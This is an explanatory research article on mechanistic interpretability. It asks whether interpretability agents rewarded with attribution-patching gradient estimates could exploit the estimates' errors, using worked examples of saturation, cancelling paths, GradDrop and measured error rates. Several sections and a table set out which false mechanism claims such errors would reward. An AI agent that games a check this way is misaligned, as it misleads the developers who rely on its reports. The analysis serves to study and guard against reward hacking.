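# Can interpretability agents exploit the gradient approximations used to reward them?

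## Mechanism claims and two ways of testing them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Many of its findings are claims about small parts of a model. One well-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. Attention heads carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this answer in part to head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9), which attends to "Mary" and copies the name to the output. When they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with the contribution it made for a sentence about three unrelated people, the model's preference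 for the correct name dropped sharply.

A mechanism claim is a statement that a component, or a set of components, does or does not cause a given behaviour, and it often includes the size of the effect. One example is the claim that head 9.9 helps to cause the answer "Mary". A component is any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head, a neuron, or an edge (the connection between two parts). The further statement that head 9.9 copies names describes what the head does rather than whether it affects the behaviour, and Wang and colleagues ran separate experiments to support it.

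Their full explanation covers 26 heads, for one sentence pattern in one small model. Such work takes several researchers a lot of time, and Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, describe human expertise as the bottleneck. One response is the interpretability agent, an AI system that proposes and tests mechanism claims about a model with little human direction. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that such agents can produce useful explanations of circuits, the sets of components behind a behaviour. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built made 6,382 calls to its experimental tools over six circuit-analysis tasks, about 14 for each analysis of a component. A developer who wants to pick the better of two reports, compare two agents or train a new one needs every claim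 judged. People cannot judge claims at that rate, so the developer wants a program that takes in a claim and returns a score.

### The exact test: activation patching

The standard causal test is activation patching. It needs two prompts. On the clean prompt the model shows the behaviour in question; the contrasting prompt is similar but differs in some key respect. It also needs an output score, a single number that expresses how strongly the model shows the behaviour. The test then runs as follows:

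1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store the component's activation, meaning the numbers that the component computes.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the output score.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with the stored one, let all later layers recompute, and record the new score.

The change in score between the last two runs is the component's effect on that output score for that prompt pair. This effect is exact because it is measured without approximation, but it may differ for other prompts.

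The choice of contrasting prompt determines which components the test identifies. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching with activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that handle the landmark. Patching with activations from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt identifies components that handle the language, and may not affect those that recall the fact. The result can also depend on the direction of the patch. Inserting a contrasting activation into the clean run, as above, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while inserting a clean activation into the contrasting run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it.

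Two output scores are common, the logit difference and the log-probability. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw number, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Wang and colleagues report that in GPT-2 small it averages 3.56 across 100,000 sentences of this type, and that the model prefers the right name in 99.3% of them. The log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because it is nearly a linear sum of the contributions of individual components, whereas the log-probability barely rises once the right token is already the model's top guess.

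### The gradient estimate: attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the third run with a calculation. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it as a linear approximation to activation patching that uses gradients. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, set the two quantities side by side, and with d for the change in activation they read:

exact effect = M(a + d) − M(a)

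gradient estimate = grad M(a) · d

Here a is the component's activation on the clean prompt, which is one number for a neuron and a list of numbers for an attention head. The difference d is the contrasting activation minus the clean one, so activation patching replaces a with a + d. M is the output score as a function of this one activation. The prompt and the rest of the model's computation stay fixed, except that later layers respond to the change. M(a) is therefore the score on the clean prompt, and M(a + d) is the score after the patch.

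The gradient, grad M(a), is a list with one entry for each number in a. Each entry is the rate at which the output score would change if that number changed by a tiny amount. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

As an invented example, suppose a head's activation consists of two numbers, (1.0, 2.0) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 2.5) on the contrasting one, so that d is (−0.5, 0.5). If the gradient is (2, −1), the estimate is 2 × (−0.5) + (−1) × 0.5 = −1.5, so patching the head should lower the logit difference by 1.5. If the patched run actually lowers it from 3.5 to 2.3, the exact effect is −1.2. The approximation error is the exact effect minus the gradient estimate, or −1.2 − (−1.5) = 0.3. The estimate overstates the component's effect because it is larger in size than the exact effect. An estimate of −0.4 would understate it.

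The calculation takes the slope of the score at the clean activation and extends it in a straight line to the contrasting activation. This estimate matches the actual change in the score if the score is linear over that distance, but the two can differ if the score curves, notably for components that are saturated or whose effects cancel.

The choice of output score can also make the method fail completely. Some researchers use the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from those of the unmodified model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the KL divergence is zero, its minimum, when nothing has been patched. The slope there is also zero, so every component would receive an estimate of zero. A gradient check, meaning any test of a mechanism claim that uses attribution patching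 or a refinement of it instead of the exact intervention, therefore has to use a different score, such as the logit difference.

### What each test costs

Compute is usually measured in forward passes, each of which is one run of the model on one prompt. A single exact test needs only three, according to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts. Two of those three also serve for every other component on the same pair of prompts, so each further component adds only one. The total becomes large with many components and prompt pairs, because every component needs its own pass on every pair.

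Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. The forward passes, on the clean and the contrasting prompt, give a and d for every component. The backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients during ordinary training, works back from the output score through the layers and gives the gradient for every activation in the model. Calculating the estimates from these values then takes only multiplication and addition.

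How much computation this saves depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and running an extra forward pass for each is easy in so small a model. Testing each of its roughly 32,000 edges takes far more passes. In large models, testing every component individually becomes impractical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each position in the text as a separate node. Testing them all exactly would take 2.7 billion forward passes for one pair of prompts, while the gradient estimates take three passes in all.

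Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed gradient estimates and exact patching on single layers of Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter Google model with 14,336 neurons per layer. The gradient estimates took about 0.29 seconds per layer. Exact patching of every neuron took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task, or about 190 to 430 times as long.

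When claims are scored automatically and the prompts and output score stay fixed, a developer can compute the gradient estimates once, store them in a table, and score each later claim by looking it up. With 100 prompt pairs, building the table takes 200 forward and 100 backward passes, however many claims the agent submits. A developer could also tabulate the exact effects of GPT-2 small's 144 heads with about 14,600 forward passes. The gradient check is more useful where tabulating exact effects is impractical, as with neurons or edges in large models, or with agents that choose their own prompts and so require a new table each time.

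### The claims an agent can submit

Mechanism claims come in several kinds, and the two tests treat them differently.

| Claim | Exact test | Score from gradient estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The component matters | Its exact effect is larger in size than a set threshold | Its estimate is larger in size than the threshold |
| The component does not matter | Its exact effect is smaller in size than the threshold | Its estimate is smaller in size than the threshold |
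| Patching it changes the score by a stated amount | The closer the stated amount to the exact effect, the better | The closer the stated amount to the estimate, the better |
| It ranks among the top ten | Measure the exact effects of all components and sort them | Sort the estimates |
| This set of components suffices | Patch everything outside the set in one run and compare with the whole model | Add up the estimates for everything outside the set and see whether the total is near zero, or compare the set with the components that have the largest estimates |

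An exact test takes only one patched run per prompt pair if the claim is that a component matters, that it doesn't, or that its effect has a certain size. Testing a claim about a component's rank takes far more runs, because every other component has to be measured too. Gradient estimates are most convenient for claims about rank. For example, the method of Syed and colleagues ranks a model's edges by the absolute size of their gradient estimates and keeps the top k as the circuit.

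By contrast, one run with everything else patched settles whether a set of components suffices for a given prompt pair, however large the set. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model does. They also set two stricter requirements: the circuit must contain all the components the model uses for the task, and no irrelevant ones. Checking these takes many more runs.

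Gradient estimates are a poor substitute here, even when each one is accurate, because they describe components patched one at a time. Adding them up relies on what Kramár and colleagues call the node additivity assumption, that the effect of patching a set roughly equals the sum of its members' separate effects. This assumption fails when, for example, an early head influences the output only through a later one. Patching both changes the output once, but the effect appears in both estimates, so the sum counts it twice. Comparing the submitted set with the components that have the largest estimates avoids the sum, but it tests whether the set resembles the top of a ranking, which does not establish that the set can produce the behaviour alone.

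Most claims cover many prompts, so the score also depends on how the developer averages. A component may raise the output score on some prompt pairs and lower it on others. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the gradient estimates so that opposite signs don't cancel, but they define the true contribution as the absolute value of the average effect. This difference matters little when the estimates only guide a search. In a score for claims, it would create a gap between the estimated and exact effects that the gradient approximation didn't cause, so a fair comparison of the two tests needs to average both effects in the same way.

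### The score as a reward

A developer can use such a score in two ways. One is selection, in which the agent writes, say, sixteen reports on the same behaviour, the program scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Selection does not change the agent, which could have written the same report without the scoring.

In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm uses the score after each submission to adjust the agent's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that submissions like the high-scoring ones become more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, the agent can come to submit claims it would hardly ever have made at the start, and it continues to do so after the scoring stops.

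*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used both. Its agent is a small network that removes edges from GPT-2 small and chooses when to stop, which amounts to a claim that the remaining edges suffice. During training, the agent's reward rose as the set of edges shrank, but fell steeply if the set no longer reproduced the model's predictions closely enough. For behaviours outside the training set, Khadka froze the agent's weights, sampled a few attempts and kept the most faithful. Khadka measured faithfulness with real interventions on the model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also used patching results, as data for training language models to predict whether a patch would change the most likely output.

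Researchers mostly use the gradient estimates from attribution patching to shortlist components. Kramár and colleagues recommend testing each component exactly, starting with the largest estimate, so a component whose effect was overestimated takes only one wasted forward pass to rule out. If the estimate itself is the reward, no exact test follows. An agent can then receive full reward for claiming that an overestimated component matters or that an underestimated one is irrelevant. Scoring well on a check without the claim being true is reward exploitation, even if the agent doesn't intend it.

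Suppose developers select or train an interpretability agent on grad M(a) · d, a gradient approximation of the exact change M(a + d) − M(a). The question is whether the agent will come to favour claims for which the two differ, and how far exact re-tests of a sample of its claims can prevent this. No published experiment has trained an interpretability agent on this kind of reward, so an answer has to rely on measured errors, derivation and the record of agents under comparable checks.

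## Why the gradient check misjudges saturated and cancelling components

A gradient estimate is inaccurate when the slope of the output score changes between the starting activation and the patched one. These errors tend to concentrate in a few components. In a test on GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

Kramár and colleagues describe two common ways in which attribution patching misses components that matter. A saturated component feeds a nonlinear function in a region where the output barely responds to small changes, so the slope at the start is close to zero even if the full patch has a large effect. A cancelling component has effects of opposite sign along different paths, and they nearly sum to zero, so a small error on one path can be as large as the total. Nonlinear functions and cancelling paths can also produce estimates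 that are too large.

### Saturation in a single gate

The simplest example of saturation is a sigmoid, a function that turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ(x) works like a gate that is almost shut for strongly negative inputs, half open (0.5) at x = 0, and almost fully open for large positive inputs. Its slope is σ(x) × (1 − σ(x)), which peaks at 0.25 when x = 0 and shrinks towards zero on both sides. For the calculations below, suppose that a component's activation is the gate's input and that the output score equals the gate's value.

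Suppose the activation is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the contrasting one. Patching lowers the gate from 0.998 to 0.119, so the exact effect is −0.878. The slope at 6 is only about 0.0025 and the activation changes by −8, so the gradient estimate is −0.020, about 44 times too small. The component therefore appears to have almost no effect, although patching it removes most of the output score.

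The estimate can also be too large. If the activation moves from 0 to 8, the gate opens from 0.50 to almost 1.00, so the exact effect is 0.50. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimate is 8 × 0.25 = 2.0, four times too large. The linear estimate keeps growing after the gate is fully open, and here it exceeds 1, the most that any patch could change the gate's value.

| Activation moves | Exact effect | Slope at the start | Gradient estimate | Result |
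|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 6 to −2 | −0.878 | 0.0025 | −0.020 | Understated, about 44 times too small |
| from 0 to 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 | Overstated, four times too large |
| from −2 to 6 | 0.878 | 0.105 | 0.84 | About right |
| from −6 to 6 | 0.995 | 0.0025 | 0.030 | Understated, about 34 times too small |

The estimate for the move from −2 to 6 is within 5% of the exact effect, but only by luck. The slope rises from 0.105 to 0.25 and then falls almost to zero, and over this distance the rise and fall roughly offset each other. If the activation had stopped at 2, the estimate would have been 0.42 against an exact effect of 0.76. A move to 12 would have given an estimate of 1.47 against 0.88. An accurate estimate for one prompt pair is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate for another pair that moves the same component further.

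The sign of the approximation error does not show whether the approximation understates or overstates a component's effect. The error is negative both for the move from 6 to −2, where the effect is understated (−0.858), and for the move from 0 to 8, where it is overstated (−1.50).

### The direction of the patch

The estimate is far too small for the move from 6 to −2 but about right for the move from −2 to 6. Researchers use both directions. Kramár and colleagues take the gradient on the clean prompt and insert contrasting activations, whereas Nanda originally took it on the contrasting prompt and inserted clean ones. If the gate's input is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the contrasting one, only the first convention badly understates the component's effect.

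The reversed patch tests whether a component is sufficient rather than necessary, so a developer cannot choose a direction on accuracy alone. It is also unclear whether either direction is more accurate in general. Kramár and colleagues compared the two on Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, using name-completion prompts like the one about Mary and John. When they inserted clean activations into the contrasting run, the estimates ranked components notably less accurately, even with their improvements to the method. They had no satisfactory explanation for this.

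Reversing the patch would not help when the output is flat at both ends, as in the move from −6 to 6. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found such an edge in GPT-2 on name-completion prompts. They moved the edge's activation from its value on one prompt to its value on the other in five steps, computing the gradient along the way. The gradient stayed close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path, and the output responded only in between, so a gradient taken at either end would understate the edge's effect.

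*Beyond Patching* (2026) lists understatement from a flat starting point as a known failure of attribution patching on edges, and it can affect causally important ones. It plausibly also affects the very components that interpretability researchers look for. The model shows the behaviour on the clean prompt, so a head that drives the behaviour may well attend to the relevant word with a weight close to 1 on that prompt.

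### Attention weights and other places where the output is flat

Attention heads contain gates of this kind. For each position in the text, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To set how much the current position draws on an earlier one, the head multiplies the current query by the earlier key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get an attention score. A function called softmax then converts the scores for all available positions into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

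Now suppose that a patch replaces the key at one position and leaves the other keys alone. For any given query, only one score changes. Kramár and colleagues point out that the softmax then reduces to a sigmoid:

weight on the position = σ(its score − c)

Here c is the logarithm of the sum of e^(score) over all other positions. It stays constant, so the numbers for the single gate also apply to attention. A gate input of 6 corresponds to a position whose score is 6 above c, and that position receives 99.8% of the attention.

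In a hypothetical example, a head attends to a name. Full attention to the name adds 3 to the logit difference, and attention to any other word adds nothing. Replacing the key lowers the gate's input from 6 to −2, which reduces the head's contribution from 2.99 to 0.36. The exact effect is −2.63, but the gradient estimate is −0.06. With any threshold above 0.06, the gradient check would accept a claim that this key does not matter, even though the key directs nearly all of the head's attention.

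The gradient of the softmax shows when such failures can occur. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the slope of an output logit with respect to the attention score at position j as follows:

slope = w_j × (sum over all other positions k of w_k × (g_j − g_k))

Here w_j is the attention weight on position j, and g_j is the rate at which the logit changes with that weight. The slope is close to zero at both flat ends of the sigmoid. When the position receives almost no attention, this is because w_j is small. When it receives almost all the attention, this is because every other weight w_k is small.

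The slope also vanishes, for a different reason, if the positions that share the attention would all contribute the same thing, so that g_j equals g_k. Suppose two positions each have a weight of 0.5 and hold the same value. Suppressing one moves its attention to the other, and the head's output does not change. The exact effect is therefore also zero, and the gradient estimate is correct. If it is wrong to count a component with such a backup as unimportant, the fault lies in using exact interventions to measure importance, not in the gradient approximation.

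Neurons also saturate, because a neuron passes the sum of its inputs through an activation function that is nearly flat for strongly negative sums. Kramár and colleagues warn that attribution patching can strongly underestimate effects that pass through such a function. For claims about a neuron itself, they avoid the problem by patching the value after the function instead of the sum before it. An exact test gives the same result either way, since the sum determines the value, but the gradient estimates differ. In the gate example, patching the input from 6 to −2 gave an estimate of −0.020. Patching the gate's output from 0.998 to 0.119 gives −0.878, which is exact because nothing nonlinear comes afterwards. The same claim can therefore pass or fail a gradient check depending on whether the developer, or the agent, chooses to patch before or after the nonlinear function.

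Layer normalisation creates another flat region for larger components. The layers of a language model add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, and layer normalisation rescales this total to a standard length before later layers use it. Nanda compared gradient estimates with exact effects in GPT-2 small and found that the estimates were poor for the whole residual stream and the first layer of neurons, but good for the outputs of individual attention heads.

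This can happen in a simplified version of a case that Kramár and colleagues analyse. Suppose a model only divides a two-number activation by its length, and the output score is the first number of the result. Patching the activation from (1, 0) to (0, 1) lowers the score from 1 to 0. But at (1, 0) the slope of the score is zero in both directions, because lengthening the activation changes nothing after rescaling and turning it slightly barely changes the first number. The gradient therefore estimates an effect of 0, when the exact effect is −1. This problem mostly doesn't affect individual heads, because each adds only a small part of the total activation and patching one barely changes the total's direction.

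### The query-key fix

Kramár and colleagues correct for saturated attention by computing the softmax exactly and linearising only what follows. For the query of a head, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store the query.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the keys and the attention weights.
3. Combine the contrasting query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the attention weights that the head would have after the patch.
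4. Subtract the clean weights from the patched ones.
5. Multiply each difference by the gradient of the output score with respect to that attention weight, and add up the products.

In the example of the head that attends to a name, the equivalent steps for a key give the true change in the attention weight, −0.878. Each unit of weight adds 3 to the logit difference, so the corrected estimate is −2.63, the same as the exact effect.

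Keys take more computation to correct than queries, because each key affects attention at its own position and every later one, and the correction must sum the contributions from all of them. With a naive method, the computation grows with the cube of the text's length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square because changing one attention score leaves the proportions among the other weights unchanged. Correcting all queries and keys in the model then takes less computation than two forward passes.

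They tested the fix on Pythia-12B with a prompt that gives the city Barcelona and asks for its country, and a contrasting prompt about Beijing. They ranked the parts of the attention heads by exact effect and by gradient estimate, then compared the rankings. Plain attribution patching had missed many important queries and keys. Patching many of these changed the attention weights by a large amount, as expected from saturation. The fix moved most of the missed queries and keys up to roughly their correct rank, and it accounted for most of the total improvement on this prompt.

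The correction applies only to the estimates for the queries and keys themselves. If an earlier head influences the output by changing a later head's key, the estimate for the earlier head still uses the ordinary gradient through the later head's softmax. When that softmax is saturated, the gradient is close to zero, so the estimate understates the earlier head's effect. Kramár and colleagues outline how to extend the method to edges that end in a query or key, but a claim about the earlier head as a whole also covers its effects through longer paths.

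Zhang and Wang found that most of the approximation error comes from such downstream effects, meaning the response of the rest of the network. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function hardly predicts the curvature that causes the error, with a correlation of only 0.04. The single gate therefore shows what kind of error can arise, but inspecting a component's own nonlinear function is a poor way to find out which components have it. One reason may be that a saturated function is nearly straight as well as nearly flat at the starting point, so its curvature there reveals little about the bend further along.

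The query-key fix avoids this problem because it computes the softmax's final value instead of extrapolating from its slope at the start. It eliminates this source of error but no others. More general corrections use second-order terms or gradients at several points along the path.

### Estimates that are too large

The best-documented component whose effect the gradient estimate overstates is an edge that Syed and colleagues examined in a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The edge had the largest positive estimate on their plot of estimates against exact effects. Patching it slightly increased the logit difference, which means the edge slightly hindered the right answer, but the estimated increase was much larger.

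To find out why, they inserted activations partway between the clean and the contrasting one and measured the logit difference at each point. The curve was concave, bending downwards as the activation approached the contrasting value, much as the gate that moves from 0 to 8 opens quickly at first and then levels off. A straight line along the initial slope therefore ended far above the curve. Two other outliers also had concave curves.

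Syed and colleagues noticed that these further edges start at the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token and its position before the first layer. They suggest that a mixture of two embeddings is an abnormal input, because the model never receives anything halfway between two words in ordinary use. Its response to a slight shift towards another word may therefore be a poor guide to its response to that word. Nanda gives a similar reason for the poor estimates in GPT-2 small's first layer of neurons, which seems to act as an extension of the embeddings. Neither tested the explanation directly. If it is right, claims about the earliest parts of a model deserve more suspicion than claims about later heads.

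In the same model, Syed and colleagues fitted a line to the exact effects and the estimates of all edges. They took its slope of 0.531 as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The outliers are clearly overstated, but the slope does not establish that a typical edge is. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in exact effects, and a loose relationship flattens a fitted line even if the two quantities are equally large on average. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, a slope of 0.531 with 27% of the variation explained implies that the exact effects and the estimates have almost the same spread.

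Multiplication can also inflate an estimate. Edin and colleagues give the example of an activation X that feeds both the query and the key of an attention head. With a query of 4X and a key of 5X, the attention score is 20X². At X = 3 the score is 180, so setting X to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient at X = 3 is 120, so the estimated drop is 120 × 3 = 360, twice the true one. The estimate is too large because the gradient adds the effects of changing the query and the key separately, each with the other held fixed, while the real patch shrinks both together.

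The direction of the patch also matters here. Raising X from zero to 3 has an exact effect of 180, but the estimate is zero because the same multiplication that doubled the effect in the other direction makes the gradient zero at the starting point.

Overstatement has received less study than understatement because attribution patching began as a search method. Nanda argues that when generating hypotheses, missing an important component is far worse than flagging an unimportant one. Kramár and colleagues did not assess how often their estimates flag unimportant components or how closely the estimates match the size of the exact effects. Their experiments therefore give good evidence about the components that attribution patching misses, but almost none about how many false claims of importance it would reward.

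### Paths that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, along the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to it. The exact effect of a patch includes both.

Suppose a component has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but gives −0.99 for the indirect effect, that 10% error on one path makes the estimated total 0.01, a tenth of the true value. A mild nonlinearity on one path can cause this even if no part of the model is strongly saturated.

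The error in the estimated total effect grows with the degree of cancellation. Kramár and colleagues measure cancellation with the direct-effect ratio r, the size of the direct effect divided by the size of the total effect. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, the indirect effect is r − 1 times as large as the total and has the opposite sign. Overestimating its size by a fraction e therefore lowers the estimated total by e × (r − 1) of its true value. In the example, r is 10, so a 10% overestimate lowers the estimated total by 90%. When r is 1, the net indirect effect is zero, so this error doesn't arise.

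Kramár and colleagues calculated the ratio for three neurons in Pythia-12B that attribution patching had badly underestimated on the prompt about Barcelona. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. In the two neurons with high ratios, other paths offset large direct effects. By the formula above, a 10% overestimate of the indirect part would remove 44% of the estimated total at a ratio of 5.35. At 12.2 it would remove 112%, leaving a small estimate with the wrong sign.

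The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain why it was underrated. Several indirect paths could still cancel one another, but the ratio doesn't measure that. These results support the explanation, but three neurons are too few to show how common cancellation is.

The same arithmetic can also make the estimate too large. If the indirect effect is estimated at −0.81 instead of −0.90, the estimated total is 0.19, almost twice the exact 0.10. Nanda describes a related case in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over when another head stops working. The changes roughly cancel over the full patch, but the slope at the start can still be large, so the estimate can flag a head as important even though patching it changes little.

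Kramár and colleagues found that errors from cancellation tend to depend on the particular prompt pair, so averaging over many pairs makes them less of a problem. Suppose a component's paths nearly cancel on one pair out of ten, where the exact effect is 0.10 and the estimate is 0.01, and that both are 0.50 on the other nine pairs. The estimate is too small by a factor of ten on the first pair, but across all ten pairs the average exact effect is 0.460 and the average estimate is 0.451, a difference of only 2%. A claim about a single prompt pair is therefore more exposed to this error than a claim about a whole task, and an agent that chooses its own prompts can control how exposed its claims are.

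### GradDrop

To find cancelling components, Kramár and colleagues developed GradDrop, which blocks one layer at a time so that opposing paths no longer offset each other everywhere. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts, as in ordinary attribution patching.
2. Run the backward pass, but set the gradient to zero wherever it passes through the output of the first layer. This removes every path through that layer. Calculate the estimate for each component from the remaining paths.
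3. Repeat the backward pass for every other layer, blocking a different one each time. A model with L layers yields L estimates for each component.
4. For each component, take the absolute values of its L estimates, add them up and divide by L − 1.

The divisor is L − 1 because the pass that blocks the component's own layer always gives zero. Dividing by L would make an ordinary component's final score slightly too small.

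Suppose the component with an estimated direct effect of 1.00 and an estimated indirect effect of −0.99 sits in a 12-layer model, and its indirect effect runs through just one later layer. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0. Blocking the layer on the indirect path leaves only the direct effect, 1.00. Blocking any of the other ten layers changes nothing, so each of those passes gives 0.01. The sum is 1.00 + 10 × 0.01 = 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10, so GradDrop restores the score to the size of the exact effect.

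Now take a component whose paths really do cancel, with a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −1.00, both estimated correctly. Patching it does not change the output, and ordinary attribution patching correctly gives zero. With GradDrop, blocking the layer on the indirect path again leaves 1.00 and the other passes give zero, so the score is 1.00 / 11, or about 0.09.

| Component | Exact effect | Ordinary estimate | GradDrop score |
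|---|---|---|---|
| Direct +0.10, no indirect effect | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Direct +1.00, indirect −0.90 (estimated as −0.99) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Direct +1.00, indirect −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

GradDrop can hardly distinguish a component with an effect of 0.10 from one with no effect. Its score of 0.10 for the partly cancelling component matches the exact effect only by coincidence. Most of that score is the direct effect divided by 11, which is largely unrelated to the total effect. In a model with 24 layers, the same component would score 0.05. If its indirect path ran through two later layers in sequence, blocking either layer would expose the full direct effect, and the score in the 12-layer model would be 0.19.

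As a search tool, GradDrop only has to flag such components for a researcher to check with an exact test. Kramár and colleagues considered the risk of inflated scores, mainly because these would slow down the exact tests. They argue that GradDrop is unlikely to raise a score to more than about three times the ordinary estimate, since this would take a lot of cancellation between paths. That is a reasonable expectation for a typical component, but an agent may select components with heavy cancellation, for which the argument fails.

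If GradDrop scores serve as a reward with a threshold of 0.05, an agent earns full reward for claiming that patching the fully cancelling component changes the output. That claim is false, though a researcher might still find the component's two opposing paths interesting. Without GradDrop, the check would correctly reject that claim but accept the false claim that the partly cancelling component does not matter. GradDrop therefore replaces one exploitable error with another. It also averages absolute values, which discards the sign of the effect, so its scores cannot be used to check whether a component supports or suppresses an answer.

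The method needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if it reuses some intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues recommend combining GradDrop with the query-key fix mainly for single prompt pairs. For averages over many pairs, they recommend the query-key fix alone for attention and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

### Which claims the errors favour

Underestimated effects can make an incomplete set of components look complete, just as they can make a single important component look irrelevant. Suppose an agent leaves out five saturated components, each with an exact effect of 0.20 and an estimate of 0.01, and their effects add up without interacting. The check estimates a total effect of 0.05 outside the set and accepts the claim that the set is complete, although the true total is 1.00. Claims about a component's rank also depend on errors in the estimates for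 other components, since a component can enter the estimated top ten because the estimates for more important ones are too small.

| Error | Where it can arise | False claims that gain | True claims that lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated component | The output changes steeply at first and then levels off; an activation feeds both factors of a product; the estimate misses part of an opposing path; GradDrop scores a component whose paths cancel | "This component matters"; "It ranks among the top ten" | "This component does not matter" |
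| Understated component | The patch starts where the output is flat; the estimate exaggerates an opposing path | "This component does not matter"; "Nothing is missing from this set" | "This component matters"; "It ranks among the top ten" |
| Either | Any of the above | "Patching it changes the score by this amount", if the amount matches the estimate | The same claim with the exact amount |

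## How large the errors are and how well they can be predicted

Zhang and Wang compared gradient estimates with exact effects for the attention heads of six models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-9B, on three tasks. The first is the name-completion task about Mary and John, with a contrasting prompt that swaps the names. In the second, the greater-than task, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. In the third, factual recall, it completes a statement of fact. For the last two tasks, the contrasting prompt has a random token at one fixed position. The output score is the log-probability of the right token, and each test covers 35 to 280 prompts.

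Their main measure is the average absolute approximation error over the five heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of exact effects (the largest minus the smallest). For example, if the exact effects ran from −0.2 to 0.8, the range would be 1.0. Errors of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on the top five heads would average 0.2, a relative error of 20%. A single badly approximated head can therefore account for most of the relative error.

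| Model | Name completion | Greater-than | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% |

The size of the error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. Errors on factual recall are above 40% in every model, including the two largest, while errors on name completion stay between 15% and 22%. The random token in the contrasting prompt cannot fully explain this difference, because the greater-than task uses the same kind of contrast and mostly has smaller errors. The lowest error, 7.4%, is also the least reliable. Zhang and Wang note that Gemma splits the two-digit numbers in the greater-than task into separate tokens, and they left several other methods out of that test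 for this reason.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the log-probability, but switching to it would probably not reduce the error much. On neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found an error of 38.9% with the logit difference and 40.9% with the log-probability, a gap well within the margin of error.

### One misjudged head, and the rankings around it

Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small (L4H11 in Zhang and Wang's notation) belongs to the name-completion circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Across 50 prompts, its exact effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Its gradient estimate is only 0.174, which is too small by a factor of 4.4 and ranks 27th. A gradient check with a threshold of 0.5 would reject the true claim that this head matters and accept the false claim that it does not. The known circuit has 26 heads, so an agent that submitted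 the 26 heads with the largest estimates would leave this one out.

Of the 26 heads with the largest exact effects, only head 4.11 is missing from that set. Swapping the names changes its activation by a large amount. Zhang and Wang regard it as typical of such heads, whose effects the gradient tends to understate.

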